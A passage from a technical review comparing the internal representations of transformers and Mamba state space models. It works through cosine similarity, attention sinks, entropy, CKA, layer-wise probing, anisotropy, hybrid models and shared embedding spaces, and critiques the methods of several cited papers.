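| Model | Same token, adjacent layers | Different tokens, same layer |
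|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 90–100%, then 70% at the last layer | about 90%, then about 30% near the end |
| Pythia-2.8B | 90–100%, then 70% at the last layer | about 70%, then about 30% near the end |
| Mamba2-2.7B | 20–40% up to layer 51, then rising to 80% | about 30%, with no comparable late rise |
| Mamba-2.8B | 30% at first, zero or below at layers 30 and 41, then rising to 60% | about 10%, then rising from layer 40 to 70% |

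Hoang and colleagues interpret the right-hand column as a difference in oversmoothing, where tokens' activations become so alike that a network loses the distinctions between them. They say transformers make tokens alike early and separate them again at the end, while state space models keep tokens distinct for longer and merge them late. Only Mamba-2.8B shows the late merging clearly, so the claim about state space models rests on one model.

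The low cosines in the left-hand column are odd, because each block adds its output to the vector already in the residual stream. If the output is at right angles to the old vector, a cosine of 30% between the old and new vectors means that the new one is 3.3 times as long. Fifty such layers in a row would lengthen the vector by a factor of about $10^{26}$. Otherwise, each block would have to erase most of what the stream held, which would be strange for a trained network, especially at the layers with a negative cosine.

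The Mamba values would be easier to explain if they came from the blocks' outputs before those are added to the residual stream. This is only a suspicion, because Hoang and colleagues define their vectors as including that addition. If it is right, the table compares residual streams in the transformers with block outputs in the Mambas, and the right-hand column has the same problem.

Hoang and colleagues also computed two measures of how much activations vary over depth, smoothness and stability, where lower values mean less variation. Mamba-2.8B had the lowest stability score at 2,000 tokens (0.36), followed by Pythia (1.15), Mamba2-2.7B (3.28) and GPT-Neo (3.82). Since the order mixes the architectures, they conclude that these properties depend on the particular model. However, both measures use absolute differences, so doubling all of a model's activations would double its scores. Mamba-2.8B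 can therefore look the steadiest by these scores and the least steady by cosine similarity simply because its activations are small.

### Shared directions and attention sinks

A high average cosine between tokens does not have to mean that the tokens have lost their differences. Scale each activation to length one and call the result $u_i$, with mean $\bar u$. Then

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(r_i, r_j) = \frac{n\|\bar u\|^2 - 1}{n-1} \approx \|\bar u\|^2$$

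So the inter-token measure depends only on the size of the component that tokens share. A score of 90% means that a shared vector accounts for about 90% of each token's squared length on average. If that vector is the same for every text, it is a constant offset that later layers can learn to ignore. The other 10% could still distinguish every token from the rest. Subtracting the mean activation over many texts before taking cosines would separate a constant offset from tokens actually becoming more alike, but the published figures use raw activations.

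Transformers have a second peculiarity that might seem to explain the result. Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token of a text, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in transformers from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, the first token's activation grows to at least a thousand times its usual magnitude at the depth where sinks appear. In Pythia-410M this always happens at layer 5. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces sinks to one layer, where the first token's magnitude jumps and its vector becomes nearly identical across inputs.

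The giant first token can barely affect the average cosine, though, because cosines ignore length and, with 2,000 tokens, it appears in only 0.1% of the pairs. Heads that attend to it are also unlikely to be the source of the shared offset. Its value vector is close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the other tokens. The average cosine therefore mostly reflects a direction that the tokens share.

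Measures that depend on length are another matter. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used prompt entropy, which is low when a few directions account for most of the squared length of a prompt's activations:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between tokens. Entropy dipped deeply at the middle layers of Pythia-410M, while its curve was much flatter in Mamba-370M. Skean and colleagues interpreted the dip as compression, in which the transformer filters out detail.

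Much of the contrast between Pythia's dip in entropy and Mamba's flat curve may come from a single token. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens, and the first token's activation vector has length 1,000 while each of the others has length 1. The first vector's squared length is a million, and the others' squared lengths add up to 199. One direction therefore has over 99.9% of the total, and the entropy is close to zero even if the other 199 vectors are all at right angles to one another. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved a general bound of this kind, and it nearly matches the measured entropy in Pythia-410M's middle layers. They also tested the cause in LLaMA3-8B by removing what the first MLP adds to the first token. Entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 where it had previously fallen to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared.

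CKA between layers has the same weakness. Hoang and colleagues found that GPT-Neo's layer 1 still had a CKA of 90% with layer 20. In Pythia, similarity fell to 30% by the second layer, after which the pattern resembled GPT-Neo's. In both Mamba models, it fluctuated between 20% and 70% until layer 51, then rose to 90%. CKA subtracts the mean, which removes a constant offset, but a token with very large activations still dominates the inner products. Two layers that both contain such a token will have a CKA close to 100% even if they represent the remaining tokens very differently. Recomputing CKA without the first token would be a simple way to check for this effect.

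### Architecture or training?

Hoang and colleagues repeated their cosine measurement on models with random weights to find out where oversmoothing comes from. They reason that the architecture must cause any property present before training. GPT-Neo scored 75–100% with or without training. An untrained Mamba2-2.7B scored 0–25%, and higher values emerged only with training. They conclude that oversmoothing comes from the architecture in transformers but from training in Mamba.

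This experiment seems to have measured something else. For the trained GPT-Neo, a range of 75–100% roughly fits the cosine between adjacent layers, which stays between 70% and 100%, but not the cosine between tokens, which falls to about 30% near the end. If the experiment compared adjacent layers, a high score shows only that each untrained block adds a small update to the stream, not whether tokens become alike. The low Mamba score would also make sense if the vectors were separate block outputs, since two blocks with unrelated random weights should produce unrelated outputs.

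There is also little theoretical reason to expect token vectors in an untrained model to be alike. In the paper's approximation, an untrained attention head spreads its weight evenly over $n$ unrelated tokens, and the variance of their average is $1/n$ of a single token's variance. With 2,000 tokens, the average adds very little to each token's own vector. Many layers might amplify a small common part, but one layer will not create a similarity of 75%.

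Hoang and colleagues also offer a proof as support. For one layer with random Gaussian inputs, and under several simplifying assumptions, they show that a transformer's expected squared update is larger than Mamba's. This result is about the size of updates, not the similarity of tokens. It is also the opposite of what the measurements suggest, because larger updates to the same input should lower the cosine between adjacent layers, but the measured cosine is far higher in transformers. To extend the proof to many layers, they assume that every transformer block makes the larger update, which is most of what they need to prove.

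Evidence from training suggests the effect is learned, at least for the related dip in entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues examined versions of Pythia saved at different points in training and found that the giant token, the sink and the dip appear together around step 1,000 of 143,000. Skean and colleagues found that entropy in Pythia's middle layers keeps falling as training continues, while the earliest layers settle quickly. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer with narrower middle layers that avoids the collapse seen in a constant-width baseline, so attention alone does not make the collapse inevitable.

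Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict the next item from the earlier ones. They found the dip in AIM, a vision transformer that predicts image patches in order, but not in four vision transformers with other training objectives. But Mamba is also autoregressive, and its curve is much flatter. The dip may therefore require both autoregressive training and attention, which makes a sink useful.

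### Where probes work best

Hoang and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to identify, from the last token's activation, which document or identifier pair held the answer. They used 20,000 training examples and averaged the results over five runs. These results do not depend on how we interpret cosines.

On the document task, the probes worked best around layer 10 of 32 (about 31% of the way up) in both transformers, between layers 4 and 14 of 64 (6–22%) in Mamba2-2.7B, and at layer 28 or later (44% and up) in Mamba-2.8B. In GPT-Neo, the average cosine between tokens at the best depth was about 90%, yet the information the probes needed was still present. Both results can hold because the probe compares last tokens from different prompts, while the cosine compares tokens within a prompt.

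Accuracy fell towards the last layer in every model. Hoang and colleagues report a smaller fall for state space models, which is true of the document task at 2,000 tokens, where GPT-Neo lost 26.0 percentage points, Mamba2-2.7B 10.3 and Mamba-2.8B 6.1. Their identifier task gives a different picture at the same length:

| Model | Best layer | Last layer | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 89.1% | 62.7% | 26.4 |
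| Pythia-2.8B | 99.9% | 90.5% | 9.4 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 81.5% | 55.0% | 26.5 |
| Mamba2-2.7B | 88.6% | 52.2% | 36.4 |

Here Pythia lost the least and Mamba2-2.7B the most. A middle layer still outperforms the last one in both architectures, but the size of the gap depends on the model and the task.

Longer prompts also made the probes less accurate. Averaged over both tasks, probe accuracy at Mamba-2.8B's last layer fell from 93.0% at 300 tokens to 36.7% at 4,000. Hoang and colleagues attribute such declines to limited capacity, but a longer prompt also contains more documents or pairs, which gives the probe more possible answers. Failure at the last token doesn't show that Mamba has lost the answer, which might still be in the recurrent state without having reached the residual stream.

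Skean and colleagues found the same advantage for middle layers on very different tasks. They used each layer's activations as text embeddings, single vectors that represent whole texts, and scored them on 32 tasks such as classification and clustering. In *Layer by Layer*, they report that the best layer was often near mid-depth and beat the last one by between 2% and 16%. The exact figures for Mamba are in an earlier paper by Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), *Does Representation Matter?*:

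| Model | Last layer, average score | Best layer, average score | Tasks where the last layer was not best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 49.8% | 53.3% | 96.6% |
| Mamba-130M | 46.9% | 50.9% | 100% |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Both models have 24 layers, so if all layers were equally good, noise alone would make a layer other than the last score best in about 96% of tasks. Choosing the best layer by its score also inflates that score. Still, the average gains of 3.5 and 4.0 points are probably too large to be noise alone, and they are similar in the two architectures.

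Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models in *Reading Between the Layers* and found that the best layer was somewhat later in Mamba-130M (median depth 67%) than in four transformers that predict the next token (54%). The Mamba figure comes from only eight cases, and Batra and colleagues call their evidence on state space models limited. The transformer figure comes entirely from multiple-choice questions, on which an early layer often came within a percentage point of the best.

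### Splitting a layer's update

A probe shows what an activation contains, but not what the next layer does to it. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, splits the step from one layer to the next into a part that depends only on the token's own activation and a remainder:

$$r_t^{(l+1)} = T\big(r_t^{(l)}\big) + e_t$$

$T$ is a linear map that varies from one region of activation space to another. Yoo fits it as follows:

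1. Collect activations at two consecutive layers for about 16,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.
2. For a given token, find the 64 collected activations at the lower layer with the highest cosine to its own.
3. Use least squares to fit the linear map that best turns these 64 neighbours into their activations at the next layer. The main results limit this map to rank 64, meaning that its outputs span at most 64 directions.
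4. Apply the map to the token. Whatever it fails to predict is the remainder, $e_t$.

To see how much the remainder matters, Yoo replaces the true next activation with the prediction $T(r_t^{(l)})$, runs the rest of the model, and measures how far the next-token probabilities move. The Spearman correlation between the relative size of the remainder and this change in output, averaged over layers, was:

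| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.906 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.883 |
| Mamba-370M | 0.865 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.837 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.804 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.605 |

DistilGPT2, a small transformer, had only 0.321. The gap between it and the Pythia models is larger than any gap between Pythia and Mamba, so these numbers are not evidence of an architectural difference. Yoo concludes that both architectures mostly update tokens one at a time, and that the functionally important computation is concentrated in the rest of the update.

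The correlation alone cannot establish the second point, because a larger error in an activation usually changes the output more, whatever the error consists of. A control with random errors of the same sizes would show whether the remainder changes the output more than its size predicts.

Yoo warns against equating $T$ with the work of the MLP and $e_t$ with the information that attention or the recurrent state brings from other tokens. Either term can contain some of both. If an attention head adds nearly the same vector to all similar tokens, the fitted map can predict that addition, so the contribution of other tokens ends up in $T$. A strongly nonlinear response to the token's own activation ends up in $e_t$, because a linear map cannot fit it.

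The fit itself can also create a remainder. Activations in these models have between 512 and 2,048 entries, but each map is fitted to only 64 neighbours, so many different maps would fit all 64 perfectly. The standard least-squares solution sends to zero any part of an activation that the neighbours do not span. That part would then appear as a remainder even if the layer left every activation unchanged.

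The results also depend on the type of map. For linear maps, the correlation between the size of the remainder and the change in output was 0.80 in the layers they predicted well but only 0.06 in the layers they predicted worst, where small nonlinear networks still gave 0.53. So in layers where most of the update is unexplained, the size of the linear remainder is almost useless as a guide to its importance. A more direct way to measure how much attention or state mixing contributes would be to remove that component's output and see what changes.

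### Choosing a layer to probe

Probing only the last layer will often underestimate what a model represents, in Mamba as much as in transformers. The best layer for one architecture also may not be the best for the other. In Hoang and colleagues' document task, Pythia peaked at 31% depth, Mamba2-2.7B earlier, and Mamba-2.8B later. If a study compares two models at only one relative depth, a gap in probe accuracy may mean only that the models peak at different depths.

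The best layer also depends on how the researcher reduces a text to one vector. Across all the models Batra and colleagues tested, most of them bidirectional transformers, the best layer was in the first third of the network in 61% of cases when they averaged over all tokens. When they used a special classification token, it was in the last third in 67% of cases. Comparisons between architectures should therefore use the same reduction for each.

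Batra and colleagues give a formula for choosing a layer from the shape of its activations, without labels. For Mamba-130M, the chosen layers beat the last layer by 4.6 points on average, but they were among the three best in only one of eight cases. When labels are available, it is better to probe every layer, choose one on validation data, and report its accuracy on separate test data.

How well a probe performs also depends on where in the block it is applied. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 probing evaluations on language and vision transformers. For language models, they recommend a fixed location at 60% depth, at the output of the second normalisation step, just before the MLP. On average, probing there recovered 86% of the gain available from the best location. Mamba has no equivalent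 location, so comparisons with transformers still have to use the residual stream, even if transformer probes score higher elsewhere.

The best layer for a probe may not be the best layer for an intervention. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that performance on embedding tasks peaks at middle depth, while text generation keeps improving through the later layers. A probe at layer 10 may identify the right document before the model has used that information to produce an answer. Patching would show whether the model has used it. The tuned lens, which translates each layer's activation into a next-token prediction, can show at which layer the answer starts to emerge.

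## Comparing whole activation spaces between architectures

Wolfram and Schein compared the layers of 24 open models from five developers, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They ran each model on the same 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of mostly news articles. They saved the activation at the last token of each text and computed mutual k-NN, with $k = 10$, for every pair of layers in every pair of models.

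For two models, this gives a grid of scores with a row for each layer of the first model and a column for each layer of the second. The highest scores tend to lie along the diagonal, which means that layers at similar relative depths share the most neighbours. In the ice-climbing example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but Llama's own layers 10 and 30 shared none. Both models therefore group the texts differently at different depths, and similar groupings appear in the same order in each. The depths match only loosely, since layer 10 of 32 is 31% of the way through Llama and layer 20 of 42 is 48% of the way through Gemma.

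To test the pattern, Wolfram and Schein compared the average scores on and off the diagonal. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence. So they also cut each grid into blocks of five by five cells and reassembled the blocks at random 100,000 times, which keeps the local resemblance but breaks up the diagonal. For every pair of models, the difference in the real grid was larger than the difference in at least 99.5% of the scrambled grids.

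Wolfram and Schein mostly describe their finding as one about transformers, but one of their models, FalconMamba-7B, has no attention. Every pair of models passed the test, including FalconMamba's 23 pairs with transformers. The test is coarse for some of those pairs, because a grid that isn't square has no exact diagonal. For a grid with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, where $n \ge m$, Wolfram and Schein count cell $(i, j)$ as part of the diagonal if $j \le i \le j + n - m$. FalconMamba has 64 layers and Llama-3.2-1B has 16, so their "diagonal" contains 784 of the 1,024 cells. For this pair, passing the test shows only that layers at very different depths are less alike than the rest.

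The diagonal also depends on the input. With 2,048 random strings of letters, numbers and punctuation, the models still had many neighbours in common, but the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers mostly grouped strings by their last few characters, so any early or late layer of one model resembled any early or late layer of another.

### How evenly each architecture spreads its variance

The same inputs can be neighbours in two models' activation spaces even if those spaces have very different shapes. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured the shapes in Pythia-1.4B, Falcon-7B, Mamba-1.4B, FalconMamba-7B and the 3-billion-parameter hybrid Jamba2. They computed three numbers from about 500,000 activations per layer, using text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

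RankMe estimates the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions a layer uses. It is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values $\sigma_i$ of the table of activations:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

IsoScore measures how far the covariance matrix is from one with equal variance in every direction. Its full definition takes several steps, but they simplify to a rescaled participation ratio, where $d$ is the length of an activation:

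$$\mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{\mathrm{PR} - 1}{d - 1}$$

The score is 1 when all directions have equal variance and 0 when one direction has all the variance. The third number is the share of variance along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most.

These numbers can disagree. Take the anisotropic model from the earlier CKA example, with one direction of variance 100 and a hundred directions of variance 1:

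| Activation space | RankMe | IsoScore | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction of variance 100, a hundred of variance 1 | 89 | 0.03 | 50% |
| 101 directions of variance 1 | 101 | 1 | 1% |

RankMe hardly changes because it uses singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so one high-variance direction affects it less.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that the state space models had a higher RankMe than transformers of the same size at all but the final layers. The transformers had much lower IsoScores and a larger first component. Llama 3 and Qwen2, two other transformer families, gave similar results. The IsoScore and the first component's share hardly depended on model size. Repeating the measurement on Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B with five different samples of text changed the numbers by about 1% at most, so sampling noise does not explain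 the gap.

A few unusual tokens might explain much of this gap, however. The 500,000 activations come from 1,500 texts, so about 0.3% of them belong to the first token of a text. In many transformers, the first token is an attention sink, and its activations are very large and nearly identical across texts. If they were 20 times as long as the others, they would put more than half of the total variance in one direction ($0.003 \times 20^2 = 1.2$, compared with 1 for everything else). Ben-Artzy and Schwartz do not mention excluding first tokens. First tokens are probably not the whole explanation, because Pythia's activations are also less spread out than Mamba's in the paper's plots of words from factual sentences, which are rarely the first token. Repeating the three measurements without first tokens would show how much of the gap they cause.

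### Hybrid models

If attention causes variance to concentrate, the concentration should appear at the attention layers of a hybrid model. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found this in Jamba2, where the first component's share of the variance rose at each attention layer and then declined steadily over the Mamba layers that followed.

Their account of Jamba2 contradicts itself. In one passage, they report that attention layers lower RankMe but raise IsoScore, which would mean that activations become more isotropic. But their introduction describes a sharp shift towards anisotropy, and the caption of the relevant figure describes a growing first component. The reported rise in IsoScore is probably a mistake, because under the IsoScore formula a growing first component normally lowers the score. For example, if that component's share of the variance rises from 50% to 80%, the participation ratio falls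 from between 2 and 4 to about 1.5, however the remaining variance is distributed, and IsoScore falls with it. IsoScore could rise only if the first component were small and the remaining variance became more even, which would be hard to reconcile with a falling RankMe.

Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied hybrids in more detail in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*. They tested hybrids with five kinds of recurrent layer, each at 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Massive activations are entries in the residual stream that are orders of magnitude larger than usual and occur at only a few tokens, often the first. In each text, Su and colleagues identified the token that received the most attention and followed its largest entry in the residual stream from layer to layer.

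When one layer in twelve used attention, the entry peaked immediately before an attention layer in 99.4% to 100% of cases and shrank afterwards. With more attention layers, the peaks merged. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the entry kept 7% to 27% of its peak height in the recurrent layers between two peaks when one layer in twelve used attention, and 78% to 93% when one in three did. A pure transformer, where the entry stays large through most of the middle layers, looks like the extreme case of this trend. Su and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 public models of up to 397 billion parameters, including Nemotron-H and Zamba2, which combine attention with Mamba-2.

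They also traced one peak in a model whose recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNet, a relative of Kimi Delta Attention:

1. Layer 11 writes a large value into one entry of the token's residual vector.
2. In layer 12, an attention layer, later tokens put much of their attention on that token, so it acts as an attention sink.
3. The same layer adds a value of opposite sign to the entry, which removes most of the peak.

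These peaks affect what the model can do. In six Gated DeltaNet hybrids, Su and colleagues set the four largest entries of the first token's vector to zero before every attention layer. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. On the hardest of three retrieval tests, which hide a fact in a long text, it fell from 36.9% to 4.3%, while accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell only about three points. As a control, they set four random entries to zero in two of the models, and retrieval accuracy stayed close to normal.

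Su and colleagues found that massive activations peak before attention and shrink after it, whereas Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that Jamba2's first component grows at attention layers and shrinks later. If giant tokens caused Jamba2's large first component, that component should peak one layer earlier. The mismatch may arise because Jamba2, which Su and colleagues did not test, behaves differently. The two papers may also number layers differently, since some software stores a layer's input under that layer's number and some stores its output. Or Jamba2's first component may have little to do with giant tokens. Removing the first token of each text and recomputing the first component would help distinguish these explanations.

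### Does attention cause anisotropy?

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that self-attention itself makes activations anisotropic, meaning that they point in similar directions. An older explanation is that training keeps pushing the vectors of rare and unused tokens the same way, which makes all activations drift in a shared direction. Godey and colleagues reasoned that models which process single characters should then be much less anisotropic, because they have hardly any rare tokens. But these models were also anisotropic in at least one layer each, as were most transformers for speech and images. Most of the convolutional image models, which have no attention, were close to isotropic.

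Godey and colleagues also proposed that anisotropy arises because it helps attention heads concentrate on a few tokens, which requires large inner products between queries and keys. In BERT, an older transformer, the average query and the average key in most heads drifted into alignment during training, pointing in either the same or opposite directions. This made the inner products larger and the attention sharper. Adding a shared vector to the inputs of an untrained block also sharpened its attention. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and does not prove that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

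Ben-Artzy and Schwartz cite Godey and colleagues in support of their own result, but the two papers use "anisotropy" for different properties. Godey and colleagues measure the average cosine between activations, as Hoang and colleagues did between tokens. An offset shared by all activations raises this average but does not affect IsoScore or the first component's share, which describe variance around the mean. If every activation were the same long vector plus a little isotropic noise, the average cosine would be close to 1 and the IsoScore would be 1. Explaining the shared offset therefore does not necessarily explain the dominant component.

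In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) emphasise training and word frequency. They tracked the input embeddings of Pythia and SmolLM2 models across training checkpoints. Frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. Bernas and colleagues argue that such tight clusters hide the curvature of the space and favour a few nearly flat directions, which training then amplifies. In support, they found that directions extracted from the activations contained an unusually large share of the training gradient.

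Word frequency may well contribute to anisotropy, but it cannot by itself explain why Pythia is more anisotropic than Mamba, because both models were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Another suspected cause in this literature is weight tying, the use of one matrix for both embedding and predicting tokens. If weight tying explained the difference, Mamba would be the more anisotropic model, because only Mamba ties its weights.

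Training settings are harder to rule out. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) treats hyperparameters as a possible cause of differences in the effective rank of a model's output matrix, and Pythia and Mamba were trained with different ones. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz cite Machina and Mercer's 2024 paper, *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, for the finding that Pythia models are less anisotropic than other transformers, but they still found Pythia much more anisotropic than Mamba.

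Su and colleagues provide the best causal evidence, although it concerns only massive activations. They trained 24-layer hybrids that differed only in whether their single attention layer came early, in the middle or late. The massive activations always peaked just before that layer, so its position determined where the peak appeared.

They then added an output gate, which lets the model scale down what attention returns. This made the peak much smaller but did not remove it. A head without a gate has few ways to contribute nothing, and one is to put its weight on a sink token, so much of the effect may come from this limitation of ordinary attention. No comparable experiment exists for the rest of the variance that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured, so attention is a plausible but unproven cause of the general difference.

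### Does the difference in shape affect the content?

A more isotropic space might be able to hold more information. To test this, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained an autoencoder at each layer to compress activations to a bottleneck of $r$ numbers and reconstruct them. They then replaced one token's activation with its reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and measured how much the output probabilities changed.

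Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B lost similar amounts of information at most layers. With 512 numbers in the bottleneck, their curves of loss over depth had a correlation of 0.91. With 64 numbers the correlation was 0.86, but a stricter measure that also penalises differences in level gave 0.64, so the agreement is weaker under heavy compression. These figures exclude the last layer, where compression harmed Mamba far more than Pythia.

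Next they looked at facts, using LAMA, a dataset of sentences from Wikipedia labelled with relations such as a place's continent or a person's occupation. They trained linear probes to identify the object of the relation, and limited the number of directions a probe could use by factoring its weights:

$$W = AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of possible answers. Probes of the same rank $r$ reached similar accuracy in both architectures. Removing the directions of largest variance before training the probe lowered accuracy by a similar amount in both, even though the first component is much larger in Pythia. That component therefore doesn't mainly encode the answers to these questions.

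The task may be too easy to reveal much about factual knowledge, because Ben-Artzy and Schwartz take the activation at the final token of the object itself. In a sentence about the history of Western culture in Europe, the probe gets the activation at "Europe" and has to answer "Europe". A model that only tracks the current word would pass. Probing at the subject, before the answer has appeared, would better test whether the two architectures store facts in subspaces of similar size.

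The difference in shape also has no obvious effect on quality. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* summarises conflicting evidence. Several studies link low effective rank to poor performance in small Pythia models, but another found that making activations isotropic again often didn't improve performance significantly.

### Similarity within one relation

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also compared Pythia and Mamba directly with whitened CKA. Scores were much higher for inputs from a single relation, such as "continent", than for general text. They conclude that the architectures differ globally but represent specific concepts similarly.

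They report no null baseline for these scores, and the baseline probably differs between general text and the relations. For general text they used about 10,000 tokens. After whitening, two unrelated models with 2,048 numbers per activation would score about 0.20. The samples for the relations are much smaller, since LAMA has at most 1,000 facts per relation and about 830 on average. If the whitened activations were still isotropic within a relation, two unrelated models would score about 0.71 ($2{,}048/(830 + 2{,}048)$). They probably aren't, because examples of the same relation resemble each other. If each model effectively used only 100 directions within a relation, the baseline would be 0.11. The difference in baselines could therefore create a large gap in scores between the relations and general text, or almost none.

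Ben-Artzy and Schwartz show that their scores hardly change from one random sample to another. That rules out noise but not this bias, which raises the score by about the same amount in every sample.

Their result without whitening is a better defence, with an average CKA of 0.78 for the relations and 0.52 for general text. The CKA expected by chance is low when activations are strongly anisotropic. If Pythia effectively used 4 directions and Mamba 1,000, unrelated models would score only about 0.05 on a relation. So the gap probably isn't a sampling artifact, although shuffling the facts within each relation would settle whether it is.

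Debiased CKA, which corrects the formula itself, is an alternative to shuffling. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares random matrices with 1,024 rows and up to 250,000 columns, and finds that debiased CKA correctly detects no similarity between them at any width. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to activations raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA.

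Neither correction would show what the similarity comes from. Many facts about continents share an object, such as "Europe", and the activations come from that object's token. Two models that put all cases of "Europe" in one place and all cases of "Asia" in another will have a high CKA, even if neither represents a continent as anything more than a word.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz computed mutual k-NN on 10,000 individual tokens of general text and found high overlap at corresponding depths between Pythia and Mamba, and between Falcon-7B and FalconMamba-7B. Some of this overlap must come from repeated words, because the nearest neighbours of one "however" are likely to be other occurrences of "however". But repeated words cannot easily explain why the overlap is highest at matching depths, since the words are the same at every layer.

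Pythia's neighbourhoods matched the finished Mamba's about as well after 5,000 steps, roughly 4% of training, as they did at the end. IsoScore and the first component's share took until about 25% of training to settle, while RankMe rose and then fell. No saved versions of Mamba from earlier in training were available, so we don't know whether its neighbourhoods also form this early.

### One shared space for five models

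Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, compared Mamba-1.4B with four transformers of similar size: Pythia-1.4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B. They wrote two sets of 200 short texts, with 20 texts in each of ten categories, such as questions, logical reasoning and source code. They averaged the activations of all tokens in each text to get one vector per text. Their main comparisons exclude source code and non-English text, which were far from everything else in every model's activation space, so 160 texts remain in each set.

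At the final layer, two models had the same text as the nearest neighbour in 32% of cases on the first set and 41% on the second. These rates are 50 to 65 times the chance rate of 0.6% (1 in 159), but the categories account for part of the agreement. If each model's nearest neighbour were a random text from the right category, two models would agree in 5% of cases (1 in 19). The observed agreement is at least six times that rate.

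Mamba matched the others less well at the final layer:

| Average nearest-neighbour agreement | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Two transformers | 0.388 | 0.474 |
| Mamba and a transformer | 0.230 | 0.306 |

All four pairs with Mamba scored below all six pairs of transformers on both sets. Differences in training data cannot fully explain this, because Mamba and Pythia trained on the same text and their pair still scored below every transformer pair. At 75% depth, however, the gap was only 0.014 on the first set and 0.004 on the second.

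Gabriel and colleagues looked for the reason in the last few layers. The neighbourhoods in Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo change sharply and in similar ways on entering the final layer. Mamba's change only a little, and in a different way. These three transformers therefore become more alike at the end, while Mamba stays different. Qwen changes least of all, though, so the pattern doesn't hold for every transformer. Gabriel and colleagues don't explain what causes it.

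They then built a common space for all five models with generalised Procrustes analysis. First they reduced each model's activations to 100 principal components, giving a table $X_m$ for model $m$. They then looked for a rotation or reflection $R_m$ for each model that brings the five tables as close as possible to their own average $G$:

$$\min_{\{R_m\},\,G} \sum_m \|X_m R_m - G\|_F^2, \qquad R_m^\top R_m = I$$

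The procedure rotates each table towards the current average, recomputes the average, and repeats until the result stops changing. No single model serves as the target.

Gabriel and colleagues tested the space on texts they had not used to build it. They placed one model's vector for a text in the space and checked whether the nearest of 32 candidate vectors from a second model belonged to the same text. It did in 91% of cases on the first set and 93% on the second, compared with 3% by chance. Separate linear maps between each pair of models reached 82% and 85%. One of the best, between Mamba and SmolLM2, reached 97%. So Mamba's activations contain much of the same information about these texts, even though its nearest neighbours differ more.

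The shared space worked only for some kinds of content. Gabriel and colleagues built it from eight categories of prose and then tried new kinds of text, with ten candidates each and therefore a 10% chance of success:

| New content | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Commands | 90% |
| Plain lists | 90% |
| Prose with many numbers | 81% |
| Mathematical expressions | 30% |
| Notation with many symbols and few numbers | 24% |

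Symbols were therefore the main obstacle, not numbers, though the exact boundary is uncertain with only ten texts of each type. The failure also doesn't show that the models represent notation incompatibly. Source code and non-English text did badly at first too, but when Gabriel and colleagues included examples of both when they built the space, accuracy on new examples rose from 45% to 84%. They did not try this with mathematical notation.

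Finally, they asked whether the space could help choose the best model for each question. A question's position predicted whether Pythia would answer it correctly, but only because it reflected the type of question. Pythia got all 24 arithmetic questions wrong and 21 of 24 factual questions right. Among factual questions alone, they detected no signal, although Pythia made too few mistakes there for a sensitive test. A router that used the space recognised the type of question 98% of the time but sent every question to Qwen. On four kinds of task, either Qwen or SmolLM2 always came first, so there was nothing to gain from switching.

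### Why the studies differ

All three studies find that Mamba models and transformers group texts or tokens in similar ways, with similarity well above chance. Gabriel and colleagues' results also support Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's findings on the shape of the spaces. In the middle layers of their four transformers, two principal components explained 98% to 99.8% of the variance, compared with 10% to 20% in Mamba.

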